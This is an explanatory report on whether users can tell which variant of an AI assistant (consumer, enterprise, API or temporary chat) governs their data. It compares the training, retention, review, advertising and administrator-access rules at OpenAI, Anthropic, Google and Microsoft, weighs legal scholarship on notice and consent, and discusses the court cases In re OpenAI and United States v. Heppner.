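# Whether users can tell which variant of an AI agent they are trusting with their data

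## The variants of an AI assistant and the data rules attached to them

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks given in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Copilot from Microsoft. The answers come from a model, which its developer has trained on very large amounts of text. Developers offer one model through many variants of an assistant: free and paid personal plans, workspaces for companies and schools, versions for hospitals, and a programming interface (an API) that other firms use to build their own products. These variants differ in their rules for the user's data, though they may all use the same model.

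A variant's data rules determine what can happen to a user's conversations, and the user can't learn those rules from the assistant's answers or from a product name such as ChatGPT or Gemini alone. The provider may train later models on what the user types, and it may keep a conversation for some time after the user deletes it. Employees or contractors may read some conversations. The provider may also use conversations to choose advertisements, and an employer that supplies the account may be able to open them.

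For example, an employee has a spreadsheet with the names and salaries of forty colleagues. She suspects that she earns less than others in the same job, so she pastes the sheet into an AI assistant and asks whether she does. The sheet is confidential to the company and the people in it, and she would rather the company didn't see her question. She could use a free account, a paid personal account, a temporary chat or her employer's workspace, and the answer might be identical in all four.

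### What sets the variants apart

The main difference between variants of an AI assistant is whether a consumer or a commercial contract covers them. Individuals use a consumer tier, free or paid, under the provider's standard personal terms. Organisations use an enterprise tier, which may be a workspace or an API, under commercial terms, and the provider usually does not train on their data by default.

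Paid personal plans fall under the same data rules as free ones. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says that OpenAI trains on conversations in personal workspaces on the Free, Plus and Pro plans until the user switches training off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) put Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans under one set of consumer terms that does not cover API use. A hobbyist who spends a few cents on API calls therefore has commercial terms, while a Max subscriber has consumer terms. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last revised in October 2026, applies to personal accounts with or without a paid subscription.

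The app also doesn't reliably show users which data rules apply. Personal and company accounts use the same Gemini website, but Google applies separate terms to people who sign in through a qualifying edition of Workspace, its office suite for organisations. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, falls under the consumer rules in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* when someone signs in with a Free, Pro or Max account, and under commercial rules when the account belongs to a company plan. Different rules can even apply to conversations within one app. In September 2025, Microsoft said that conversations from Microsoft 365 Copilot appear read-only in the ordinary Copilot app, and that it did not train Copilot's models on them.

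Within one account, a user can also open a temporary chat, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat. The conversation does not appear in the user's history and is usually not used for training, though the provider may store it for a time. Some variants serve a single profession. The hospital product in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, for example, has enterprise terms and is separate from the accounts OpenAI gives to individual clinicians.

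An AI agent is a system that acts for the user by, for example, reading mail, opening files or filling in forms. Delegation means giving an agent a task together with the data and access it needs, and some of that data may reach other parties. When Gemini works with a third-party service, the service handles the data it receives under its own privacy policy, and Google warns that deleting the conversation in Gemini does not delete the service's copy. If the employee gave her spreadsheet to a budgeting agent that a small firm had built on Claude's API, both Anthropic's rules and the firm's would apply. Anthropic would normally delete its copy within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, but the firm could keep another copy for as long as its own terms allowed.

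Users can learn least about how their data is handled from a model's name when the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The user's text goes to whichever company operates the servers, and the developer may receive none of it. One website might keep a spreadsheet for a day while another offering the same model keeps it forever. The company holding the data can also vary for closed models on rented cloud services. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the prompts that Anthropic requires Amazon Bedrock customers to retain stay with Amazon, while Anthropic holds those sent through its own platform.

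The same Anthropic policy is an exception to the general pattern, because its retention rule depends on the model. Some organisations have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention when these customers use its Mythos-class models. Anthropic says this is because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The terms have not changed for its other models or for consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

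### The rules at four providers

Consumer tiers have similar rules on training. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026 and found that all five trained on consumer chats by default. Microsoft also offers consumer Copilot users an opt-out. Anthropic gives new Claude users the choice when they sign up, and its *Is my data used for model training?* describes training as something users "choose to allow". Its privacy policy, however, permits training unless the user opts out. This reverses the earlier rule, which Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

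A training opt-out is a setting that stops the provider from training on a user's future conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that opting out applies to new conversations. Anthropic also excludes earlier chats from future training once a user opts out, but it does not remove them from training runs in progress or from finished models. OpenAI says that it reduces the personal information in its training data, but Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders do not really know what companies remove or how.

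Christakis found at least two providers where one click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation. If a Google user has turned saving off but sends feedback, Google also receives up to 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files, and may keep the material that reviewers examine for three years.

The consumer tiers differ more sharply in advertising. Christakis reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026 for adults on the Free plan and on Go, a subscription plan. Microsoft's *You're in control* describes personalised advertisements in Copilot that users can switch off. Google does not use Gemini chats to choose advertisements, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (July 2026) kept Claude free of advertisements.

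Enterprise tiers give individuals less privacy from their employers than consumer tiers do. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns members that an administrator may be able to read, export, keep and delete what they write. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* describes a similar power for the Primary Owner, the person who manages a company's Claude plan. Enterprise tiers give more privacy, however, from human review by the provider. Microsoft has said that it has no standing access to customers' data in the organisational Copilot, although it said this when the product had a slightly different name.

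The table sets out the rules as they stood on 5 December 2026. A dash leaves a point open.

| Provider and tier | Trains on chats by default | Retention | Human review by the provider | Advertising | Administrator access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Yes, with opt-out | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Authorised staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and (unless the user opts out) training | US test on Free and Go since February 2026; advertisers do not receive chats | None, unless an organisation claims the account |
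| OpenAI, enterprise | No | Until deletion; Enterprise owners can set a period of 90 days or more; API 30 days | For API data, authorised staff and specialised contractors | Outside the February 2026 test | May read, export and delete chats, depending on plan and configuration |
| Anthropic, consumer | Yes, unless the user opts out; choice at sign-up | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, with training on; up to 2 years after a safety flag | A small number of training staff if the user allows training; safety review after a flag | None | None |
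| Anthropic, enterprise | No | Until deletion, then up to 30 days; API 30 days; up to 2 years after a safety flag | For Mythos-class data under the 30-day rule, approved reviewers only, with a log of each access | None | Primary Owner can export chats and files |
| Google, consumer | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | 18 months by default; up to 3 years after human review; temporary chats 72 hours | A subset of chats, which Google detaches from the account before contractors see them | Google does not use chats for advertisements | None |
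| Google, enterprise | No, without permission | Gemini app 18 months by default, up to 36; side panel in Docs or Gmail from 90 days to no limit | None without permission | – | Sets retention; has audit logs of use |
| Microsoft, consumer | Yes, with opt-out; Microsoft's statements on uploaded files differ | 18 months by default | – | Personalised, with opt-out | None |
| Microsoft, enterprise | No | – | No standing access | – | – |

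Several of these companies make exceptions for legal duties and security, so the periods are best read as normal limits rather than guarantees.

Two of OpenAI's entries are more complicated than they look. The first depends on the date. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, captured OpenAI's enterprise privacy page on 22 May and 28 May 2026. The earlier version said that only workspace members could view their own conversations and that each member decided whether to keep them. The later version said that administrators could view, export and delete members' conversations and set how long the workspace kept its data. The captures show only that the wording changed, and administrators may already have had some of these powers. Even so, an employee who had read only the earlier version would have had an outdated idea of the page's terms by 28 May.

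The second difficulty concerns ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's workspace for smaller organisations. OpenAI includes it among the managed accounts whose administrators may be able to read and export members' chats. But OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* states that members do not automatically see one another's chats, that usage statistics give no access to transcripts, and that a Business workspace has no data export at all. The two statements may be compatible, since the warning covers five kinds of plan and describes the most that an administrator could do. Still, someone at a small firm could read both and not know whether the owner can read her chats, so she would be wise to assume that he can.

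### One spreadsheet in four places

If the employee uses a free ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train its models on the salary sheet unless she has opted out. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and outside contractors to open the sheet to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve its models, but her employer has no access to the account. The sheet stays in her history until she deletes it. OpenAI then removes it within 30 days, unless the company has already detached the text from her account or has a legal or security reason to keep it.

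The other providers would treat the same pasted sheet differently. In a personal Gemini account, it would stay for 18 months by default. If it fell into the sample that human reviewers examine, Google could keep that copy for up to three years, even if she deleted the chat. Google first detaches such chats from the user's account, which protects the employee but leaves the forty names in the sheet. Anthropic goes somewhat further in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, where it promises tools that filter or obscure sensitive data before training, but it still advises people not to share confidential business documents.

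The way the employee shares the figures can also affect whether they are used for training. Microsoft has given two different accounts of how it treats files that consumers upload to Copilot. In the September 2025 version of its privacy FAQ, Microsoft treated a file like any other conversation, so the user's training choice covered it. In another version, Microsoft says it doesn't train on uploaded files whatever the settings, and applies the choice only to the conversation about them. Under either version, switching training off keeps the sheet out of training. Anthropic doesn't train on raw content that Claude fetches through a connector, such as a link to Google Drive, but it may train on text that the user copies into the chat. The employee pasted her sheet, so it may be used for training if she is on consumer Claude with training switched on.

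If she now pays for ChatGPT Plus, she may get a better model or higher limits, but the training default, the reasons staff may read the spreadsheet, and the 30-day period after deletion stay the same. Paying takes a user out of the advertising test only if the plan is above Go.

OpenAI does not train on temporary chats in her personal ChatGPT account. It may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and during that time the rules on staff access for abuse and legal matters still apply. Gemini keeps its temporary chats for 72 hours. If she saves a temporary chat in ChatGPT, it becomes a regular chat and follows the account's training setting.

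In the company workspace, OpenAI does not train on the sheet by default, which is what the company and the forty colleagues would want. The administrators decide how long the workspace keeps it, at least on the Enterprise plan. They can also opt in to sharing the organisation's data for training, so she no longer makes that choice. Her question about her own pay is now in an account that her employer manages. An incognito chat would not help if the company used Claude, since Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* states that owners of Team and Enterprise plans can get exports that include incognito conversations.

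The privacy ranking of the four places therefore depends on who the data is being kept from. The workspace protects best against reuse by the provider but worst against inspection by the employer. A temporary chat in a personal account comes closest to suiting the employee, but it may well break her company's policy on salary data.

OpenAI may also convert an account that an employee has been managing alone into a managed one if an organisation claims its email domain. The administrator may then gain access to the account's data. OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, also lets the company tell an employer that someone has opened an account with a work email address.

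### What "being able to tell" can mean

When people ask whether users can tell which variant they are trusting, they may have any of three abilities in mind.

The simplest test is recognition, or whether an employee can tell from the chat window if she is using the company workspace, her own Plus account or a temporary chat. Designers can help. Claude marks an incognito chat with a black border and a label. ChatGPT lets people stay signed in to a work account and a personal account and switch between them, and OpenAI asks them to check which one they are in before they start.

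A user can know which variant she is using without knowing its data rules. She may recognise her Plus account but wrongly believe that paying customers' chats are not used for training. Her mental model, which is her understanding of how the system works and where data go, would then be wrong. Companies try to correct such misunderstandings with privacy notices, which include any statement about data handling, from a full policy to one line on a screen. A privacy label is a short standardised summary modelled on food labels. A just-in-time notice appears when the user is about to share something. Of the five services that Christakis examined, only Gemini warned people in the interface itself not to enter confidential information.

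Someone with both kinds of understanding may still be unable to act on them. The employer may offer no workspace, or may block account switching, as the owner of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can. The safer setting may also disable too many features. A Gemini user who turns off "Keep activity" to prevent training loses most of what the agent offers: the saved history, the connection to Google Workspace, and the remote browser and computer that Gemini uses to carry out delegated tasks. Interfaces can add obstacles through dark patterns, which are designs that steer people towards a choice they would not otherwise make.

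People can also avoid harm without recognising which variant they are using, for example by never showing salary figures to any assistant. This limits what a given piece of evidence can prove. A survey question about whether ChatGPT trains on chats measures knowledge, but not whether respondents could identify their own account type on a screen. The number of people who have opted out depends on their knowledge, their motives and how easily they can find the setting.

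## Three views on who should choose the variant

The employee with the salary spreadsheet can choose among four places to paste it. Some privacy scholars would leave that decision to her and make companies explain the differences better. Others would limit what any provider may do with the spreadsheet, so that a bad choice does her little harm. Her employer may want to decide for her and block everything except the workspace. Legal scholars developed most of these arguments before AI assistants existed, in disputes about website privacy policies, targeted advertising and mortgage forms, and few have yet applied them to chatbots.

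### Users can choose if companies tell them clearly

Providers present the choice as the user's own. When Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025 to allow training on consumer chats, it told Claude users, "You're always in control of this setting." Existing users saw a pop-up, and after 8 October they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic encouraged them to agree by saying that their chats would help it detect scams and abuse and would make later models better at coding and reasoning. Microsoft titled a page about Copilot *You're in control*.

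On this account, a user who leaves training on gives the provider her conversations in exchange for a better assistant, for herself or for other people. Companies have an interest in describing this as a trade, but some academics also defend the idea.

In *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2012) starts from the American rules for websites, which at the time required little more than a published privacy policy. In theory, people read these policies, compare services and leave the ones they dislike, which gives companies a reason to treat data well. Calo admits that this rarely happens. He and a colleague once tried to test a short privacy policy against a long one, but gave up because no participant clicked on either. He also concedes that tables, icons and labels had improved people's understanding only marginally.

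Calo still defends notice. Adapting Churchill's remark about democracy, he calls it "the worst regulatory mechanism, except for all of the alternatives". A ban can stop useful products that nobody foresaw. His example is Google Flu Trends, which relied on long-term patterns in people's searches and might not have existed if the law had forbidden companies to store searches. People also want different amounts of privacy, and on the view Calo sets out, someone who values it little should be free to exchange her data for something she values more. A student who wants help with photosynthesis may be happy with a free assistant that shows advertisements and trains on his questions, but a therapist writing up a session would not be. A rule strict enough for the therapist could leave the student without his free assistant.

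Calo's main reply to the sceptics is that they have mostly judged one kind of notice, the long privacy policy that people must stop to read. Its failure doesn't show that every way of informing people fails, and lawmakers may have picked the wrong form. He is interested in what he calls visceral notice, which changes how a product looks, sounds or behaves so that people grasp a fact about it without reading. For example, digital cameras make no noise of their own, so lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed that camera phones should play a shutter sound. The black border that Claude puts around an incognito chat is roughly this kind of cue.

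The formality of a screen can have a similar effect. Calo describes an experiment in which Carnegie Mellon researchers asked people personal questions on either a brightly coloured page with a cartoon devil or a sober one with an official-looking seal. People answered more honestly on the casual page. In preliminary results from Calo's own study, people also believed that a casual site collected and kept less about them. An AI assistant's chat window is also casual. If the effect carries over, the employee will underestimate what the provider keeps before she reads its policy. In that case, a more formal screen might correct her impression better than more text would.

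Companies can also show people what is about to happen to their data. When Mozilla tested new Firefox features, it showed users the information it had collected and asked them to approve it before any of it left their computers. An assistant could likewise show the employee the forty names in her sheet and tell her who might read them before she pressed send.

Calo distinguishes notice from nudging, which tries to steer what people do. A notice should inform people and let them decide. By that standard, a notice succeeds if the employee understands that OpenAI may train on her sheet, even if she pastes it anyway.

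Notices can also help people who never read them. Calo points out that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, has often used companies' privacy policies as evidence against them. ConductAtlas could not have shown that OpenAI had reworded its page on administrators' powers if OpenAI had not published it. Calo suggests giving regulators and journalists separate documents with the technical detail they need, and keeping the simple cues for everyone else.

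Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, is more hopeful about labels than Calo. In a presentation to California's privacy agency, Cranor (2022) said that standard privacy labels make information easier to find and policies easier to compare, although not all later experiments have found that simpler formats help. Someone choosing between variants needs to compare them. If every variant had a label with the same five lines in the same order (training, retention, human review, advertising and administrator access), the employee could see within seconds that ChatGPT Plus has the same training default as the free plan and that the company workspace does not. Without labels, she would have to work this out from several help pages and policies.

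In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (2019), Daniel Susser pointed out that people need more information as technology gets harder to understand. He also thought it imprudent to give up existing tools for "better tools we may never get", because he saw little chance that the United States would pass the strict privacy laws that critics of notice want.

The newest defence of consent would require much more of companies. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) agree with the critics that most privacy consent today is a fiction. They would keep consent but make the company produce reliable evidence that a person understood the terms that matter. Companies already run similar checks in online ethics training, and Frischmann and Rajtmajer report preliminary experiments in which such checks proved feasible. For instance, before OpenAI could train on the salary sheet,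 the employee might have to answer correctly whether paying for Plus switches training off. If she got it wrong, OpenAI would not have her consent.

### Protection should not depend on what users understand

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, believe that decades of effort have shown that informing people doesn't work. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book of the same name, Ben-Shahar (2014) suggests that mandated disclosure is the regulatory method American lawmakers use most often and with the least success. This means any rule that makes a company or professional give people information before they decide something. He writes that "if disclosure could work, it would be working now," since regulators have tried full and summary versions, boxes, charts and scores.

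Ben-Shahar distinguishes two reasons for the failure. Overload means that a single document holds more than people can absorb, which a good designer might fix. Accumulation means that people receive too many documents, and improving one of them doesn't solve that. He compares people's attention to a common pasture on which every lawmaker grazes another animal. He gives the example of a US federal agency that scientifically tested new mortgage disclosure forms and produced one that did well in trials. But a borrower who signs for a real loan gets that form among at least 50, which together can easily run to more than a hundred pages.

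Users could also ignore an excellent label on an AI assistant. The employee, having already dismissed cookie banners and accepted an app's new terms that day, might dismiss the label just as quickly. Calo can answer that a sound or a border takes almost no attention, and that most of the notices that have failed over the years were text. He admits, though, that people may learn to ignore such cues once every product has them.

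In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue against relying on notices but do not say which rules should replace disclosure. They ask policymakers to consider which problems need regulation at all and what would actually reduce them. A reader could therefore accept their argument without wanting stricter rules for providers. One reviewer in The Regulatory Review objected that they had ignored many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. Another reviewer there agreed that disclosure fails, but called it a symptom of a society that had failed to regulate markets and let companies hide behind disclosure.

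Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, does propose rules. His *Murky Consent* (2024) examines two approaches to consent. The American system treats people as consenting if they don't opt out, while consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires people to agree actively. He thinks both fail, for reasons that would hold even if every notice were honest and well written.

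One reason is that thousands of organisations collect a person's data, so learning to judge one of them barely helps. Stricter consent makes this worse, since the GDPR calls for a separate agreement to each purpose and people click faster as the requests pile up. Frischmann and Rajtmajer propose comprehension checks, which would also be exhausting if every website used them, so they would test only the terms with serious consequences. They pick out five settings where they think the case for testing is strong. The problem may also be smaller for AI assistants than for websites, because most people probably use only a few assistants. But someone who asks an agent to plan a holiday may send her dates, passport details and budget to a dozen companies, each with its own policy.

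Solove also argues that nobody can judge a use of data before that use exists. He imagines an online shop that offers a customer 10% off if she lets it track what she looks at. She gets the discount immediately, but any harm from the tracking depends on what she looks at in future, what the shop's algorithms infer from it and what other data they combine it with. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, writes that he still can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To judge most organisations properly, he would have to question their engineers, read their contracts with other companies and inspect their algorithms.

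AI assistants provide some recent examples of this argument. Someone who chose Claude early in 2025 because Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default had to choose again that autumn. The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that the user resumed. Assistants also increasingly store facts about their users between conversations. Christakis warns in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* that these memories can build up into a profile over months or years. In OpenAI's advertising test, the system could use past chats and stored memories to select advertisements when memory was on. The employee's question about low pay might therefore influence an advertisement weeks later, which she would hardly have considered when she typed it.

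Defenders of user choice have an even harder time answering the argument about other people. The forty colleagues in the spreadsheet haven't agreed to anything, and no notice to the employee, however clear, can obtain their consent. An arrangement that suits her may harm them. Solove cites research on a related problem, in which companies use data from some people to infer facts about others. Christakis points out that a spoken conversation with an assistant can also pick up remarks by people in the background who never agreed to take part. Google advises users to ask permission before they record others, so these people's privacy depends on whether the user asks.

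Other scholars have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015), writing about online tracking by advertisers, argues that policymakers should pay more attention to rules that protect people than to rules that empower them. Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, describes consent as a way for companies to shift work and risk onto individuals, who have to gather the information, make the decision and live with the consequences if it goes badly.

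### What limits on providers would look like

Solove would not abolish consent. He would make it count for less, and he calls the result murky consent. When a user clicks "agree", the company would get only a weak licence to use her data, and regulators could find that licence invalid. The company would also owe her four duties:

- to ask for consent properly, without manipulating her
- to avoid uses that go against her reasonable expectations
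- to put her interests ahead of its own
- to avoid exposing her to unreasonable risk, even if she has agreed to it

In a book excerpt on the blog of TeachPrivacy, his training company, Solove describes these duties as a backstop to consent. For example, some providers' rules now allow them to train on the salary sheet if the employee clicks a thumbs-up button, even after opting out of training. The duty to respect expectations might prevent that.

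Solove accepts much of Calo's argument. He acknowledges that some people want to trade their data for discounts or free services, and he thinks a government that made all these decisions for them would control too much. He and Calo would both let the student exchange his chats for a free assistant, but they differ over what the company could do with the chats afterwards. The duties Solove proposes would also require regulators and courts to decide what a reasonable user expects from a product that changes every few months.

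Christakis makes more specific proposals for chatbots. He found what he calls "structural opacity" at the five providers he compared, but no pattern of abuse. He considers Gemini's warning against entering confidential information honest, but thinks it can't solve the problem while the product encourages people to confide in it. He cites a concern from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, that such warnings shift responsibility from the company to the user.

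His central proposal is Sealed Mode, a separate and clearly labelled part of an assistant for sensitive topics, starting with health. The provider would not train on these conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions, would not use them for advertising, and would delete them quickly by default. Staff could open one only in exceptional cases, and the system would log each access. Sealed Mode would go further than a temporary chat because it would restrict the provider's own staff and systems. It could also remember a patient's earlier questions without passing them to her other chats.

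Christakis wants engineering to enforce these limits where possible, because a company can rewrite a promise. He points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on servers designed so they cannot retain users' data or make it available to Apple. He also wants some form of independent checking, anything from voluntary certification to a formal seal from regulators.

However, Sealed Mode would itself be another variant that people would have to notice and choose. The employee with a question about her pay would have no reason to open a section called "Health & Wellbeing". Some of Christakis's other recommendations avoid this problem, such as stopping providers from keeping chats longer when users allow training, and preventing a feedback click from overriding an opt-out. Several of his ten recommendations are notices of the kind Calo might support, such as a message when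 an assistant shares data with another service. Christakis says the recommendations still need testing.

### Organisations can choose for their members

An organisation that buys an AI assistant can choose the variant for everyone who works there. It can negotiate the contract, ask the provider for evidence about security and block accounts it considers unsuitable. But this protects only people who use AI through an employer, school or similar body, not someone at home who asks a chatbot about a divorce. In a 2024 Deloitte survey that Christakis cites, 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. Few of them would want to do so in a workspace where an administrator might read the conversation.

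The case for letting employers choose is a good one for agents used at work, and Solove supplies much of it without drawing that conclusion. He lists what people would need to know before trusting a company with their data: whether it encrypts the data well, how it vets its suppliers, whether it trains its staff and when a court or government could get access. He uses the list to show that individuals can't give informed consent. But a large company's lawyers and security staff can ask these questions once for thousands of employees. They can also approve one assistant and reject the rest, which leaves fewer services for anyone to judge.

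Organisations can also get stronger promises. Christakis left business products out of his comparison partly because they typically come with stronger contractual and technical protections. The GDPR requires a company that processes data for another to follow that company's documented instructions, which can give an employer control that a person on consumer terms lacks. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025, for example, staff in a company workspace did not have to answer a pop-up to keep their data out of training.

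But the employer's interests are not always the same as the employee's, as her question about her own pay shows. A hospital group may have enough bargaining power to negotiate over data retention, while a bakery with six employees will probably accept the standard terms. An employer's choice also has no effect when an employee uses a personal account on her phone.

### The questions on which the views part

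The three views differ partly over how free people should be to make bad bargains, which is a question of values that no survey can settle. But each view also depends on facts that researchers can check.

| Question | What a "yes" would favour | What a "no" would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Does the variant make a practical difference to what happens to the data? | A choice by users or employers, since there is something to choose | Limits on all providers |
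| Do people recognise the variant in front of them? | Choice by users | Limits on providers, or employers that allow only one account |
| Do people know the rules that apply to it? | Choice by users | Limits on providers, unless better notices could teach people the rules |
| Do screens and default settings cause the mistakes? | Rules on design, which fit both Calo's view and Christakis's | Solove's view that the subject is too complex for individual decisions |
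| Do better notices improve understanding? | Choice by users | Limits on providers, or choice by employers |
| Does understanding change what people share? | Choice by users | Limits on providers, unless informed people are content to share |
| Can employers make the choice for their staff? | Choice by employers, for work only | Choice by users or limits on providers, at work as well as at home |

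A survey finding that most people don't know the rules would not decide between Calo and Ben-Shahar, because Calo can blame the notices people have seen and Ben-Shahar can say that no notice would have helped. To decide between them, researchers have to give people a better notice and measure what they learn. Ben-Shahar's mortgage form did well in trials, so another success in a laboratory would not answer him. A notice that still worked after months of ordinary use, among all the other messages on a person's screen, would be much stronger evidence against his position.

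Evidence about behaviour is harder to interpret. If people keep pasting in the same material after learning that a provider may train on their chats, they may have decided that the assistant is worth it, in which case Calo's kind of notice has worked. They may also have had no usable alternative, or have given too much weight to an immediate benefit, as Solove would expect. An experiment that records only what people paste cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers would also need to ask what people wanted and check whether a safer variant was available to them. Even so, a study of the employee's own preferences would not cover those of the forty colleagues whose salaries she shared.

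## What difference the variant makes in practice

Someone who mistakes her Plus account for the company workspace is harmed only if the mistake changes what happens to her data. That may be rare, since OpenAI alone stores many billions of conversations and probably few of them cause trouble for the person who typed them. If it is rare, users have little reason to learn the differences between variants. Court files from 2025 and 2026 can help check this, because they record what happened to particular groups of chats and often which plans those chats came from.

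### The order that kept deleted chats

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, including those in chats that users had deleted. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside the chats of people who had requested deletion, or anonymise them. OpenAI objected that users had chosen to delete these chats and that many privacy laws provided for such requests. By May it still had not said whether it would keep them without an order. Wang's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), dated 13 May, therefore required OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

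The order did not mention plans, but OpenAI explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, to the education plan Edu, or to API customers whose prompts OpenAI never stored. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* pointed out that the order also covered temporary chats on the affected plans.

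This division did not match the usual one between consumer and commercial terms. OpenAI did not train by default on chats in Team, the workspace it has since renamed Business, but it kept deleted Team chats in the same store as those of free users. Someone who had learned that business accounts are more private would have been wrong about deletion on Team. If the employee had deleted her salary question from a Plus account in June 2025, it would have disappeared from her history, but OpenAI would have kept a copy indefinitely. In an Enterprise workspace, OpenAI would normally have removed it within 30 days.

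OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. In October 2025 OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the remaining data, and that it was not then giving it to the Times.

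In the weeks between the court order and OpenAI's explanation of it, a user could have known her plan, read the policy and still been wrong about what the delete button did. OpenAI's deletion promise had an exception for legal duties, and *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reported that Stein suggested the user agreement allowed exactly this kind of retention. But a careful reader could learn from the exception only that OpenAI might one day keep her deleted chats, not that it had started. The order was public from 13 May, but OpenAI's explanation is dated 5 June, more than three weeks later. One user who asked the court to cancel the order said he had come across the news in an online forum, according to a report quoted on Slashdot.

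In the same lawsuit, the court later required OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations, down from the 1.4 billion the Times had at first demanded. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers. So the small firm on Team, whose deleted chats OpenAI had to keep under the first order, was exempt from the second. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the company complied after a process intended to remove or mask personal details, and that it restricted what the Times could copy or print. It adds that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in litigation.

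### A defendant's exchanges with Claude

Chats can also reach a court because the user kept copies. Federal prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not asked him to use Claude, but he typed in some of what they had told him and later gave them the results. FBI agents who searched his home in connection with his arrest that November took about 31 documents recording these chats.

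His lawyers argued that two legal protections kept the documents from the government. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material that lawyers, and in some courts the parties themselves, prepare for litigation. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both arguments on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later.

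In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the privilege claim on three grounds. The first was that Claude is not a lawyer, which he wrote was enough to dispose of the claim. The second was that the exchanges were not confidential. The third, which he thought was perhaps closer, was that Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice, which Claude says it cannot give. The work product claim failed because the lawyers had not directed Heppner's work and the documents did not reflect their strategy when he created them.

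The privacy policy mattered only to the second ground, confidentiality. Rakoff cited a February 2025 version, which he read as allowing Anthropic to train on users' inputs and Claude's outputs and to disclose personal data in connection with litigation, even without a subpoena. He also quoted a January 2026 order in the OpenAI copyright case, which held that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a platform and that the platform keeps in the normal course of business.

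The passage about training is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's default of not training on consumer chats, which lasted until the autumn of 2025. Rakoff did not discuss Heppner's training setting or name his plan. He called Claude a "publicly available" platform, and the description of it as a consumer version came from commentators such as the law firm Proskauer. Under Rakoff's reasoning, keeping training off would apparently not have helped a user.

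Heppner's choice of plan does not by itself explain why he lost. Proskauer's *SDNY Addresses Privilege and Work Product Implications* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves open whether the confidentiality analysis would differ for an enterprise product with confidentiality terms, but warns that such terms do not create privilege by themselves. An article in the National Law Review goes further, arguing that the ruling depended on two facts, the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and that changing either would change the analysis. That gives the terms too much weight, because Claude would still not be a lawyer in an enterprise account, and Rakoff considered that point sufficient to deny privilege.

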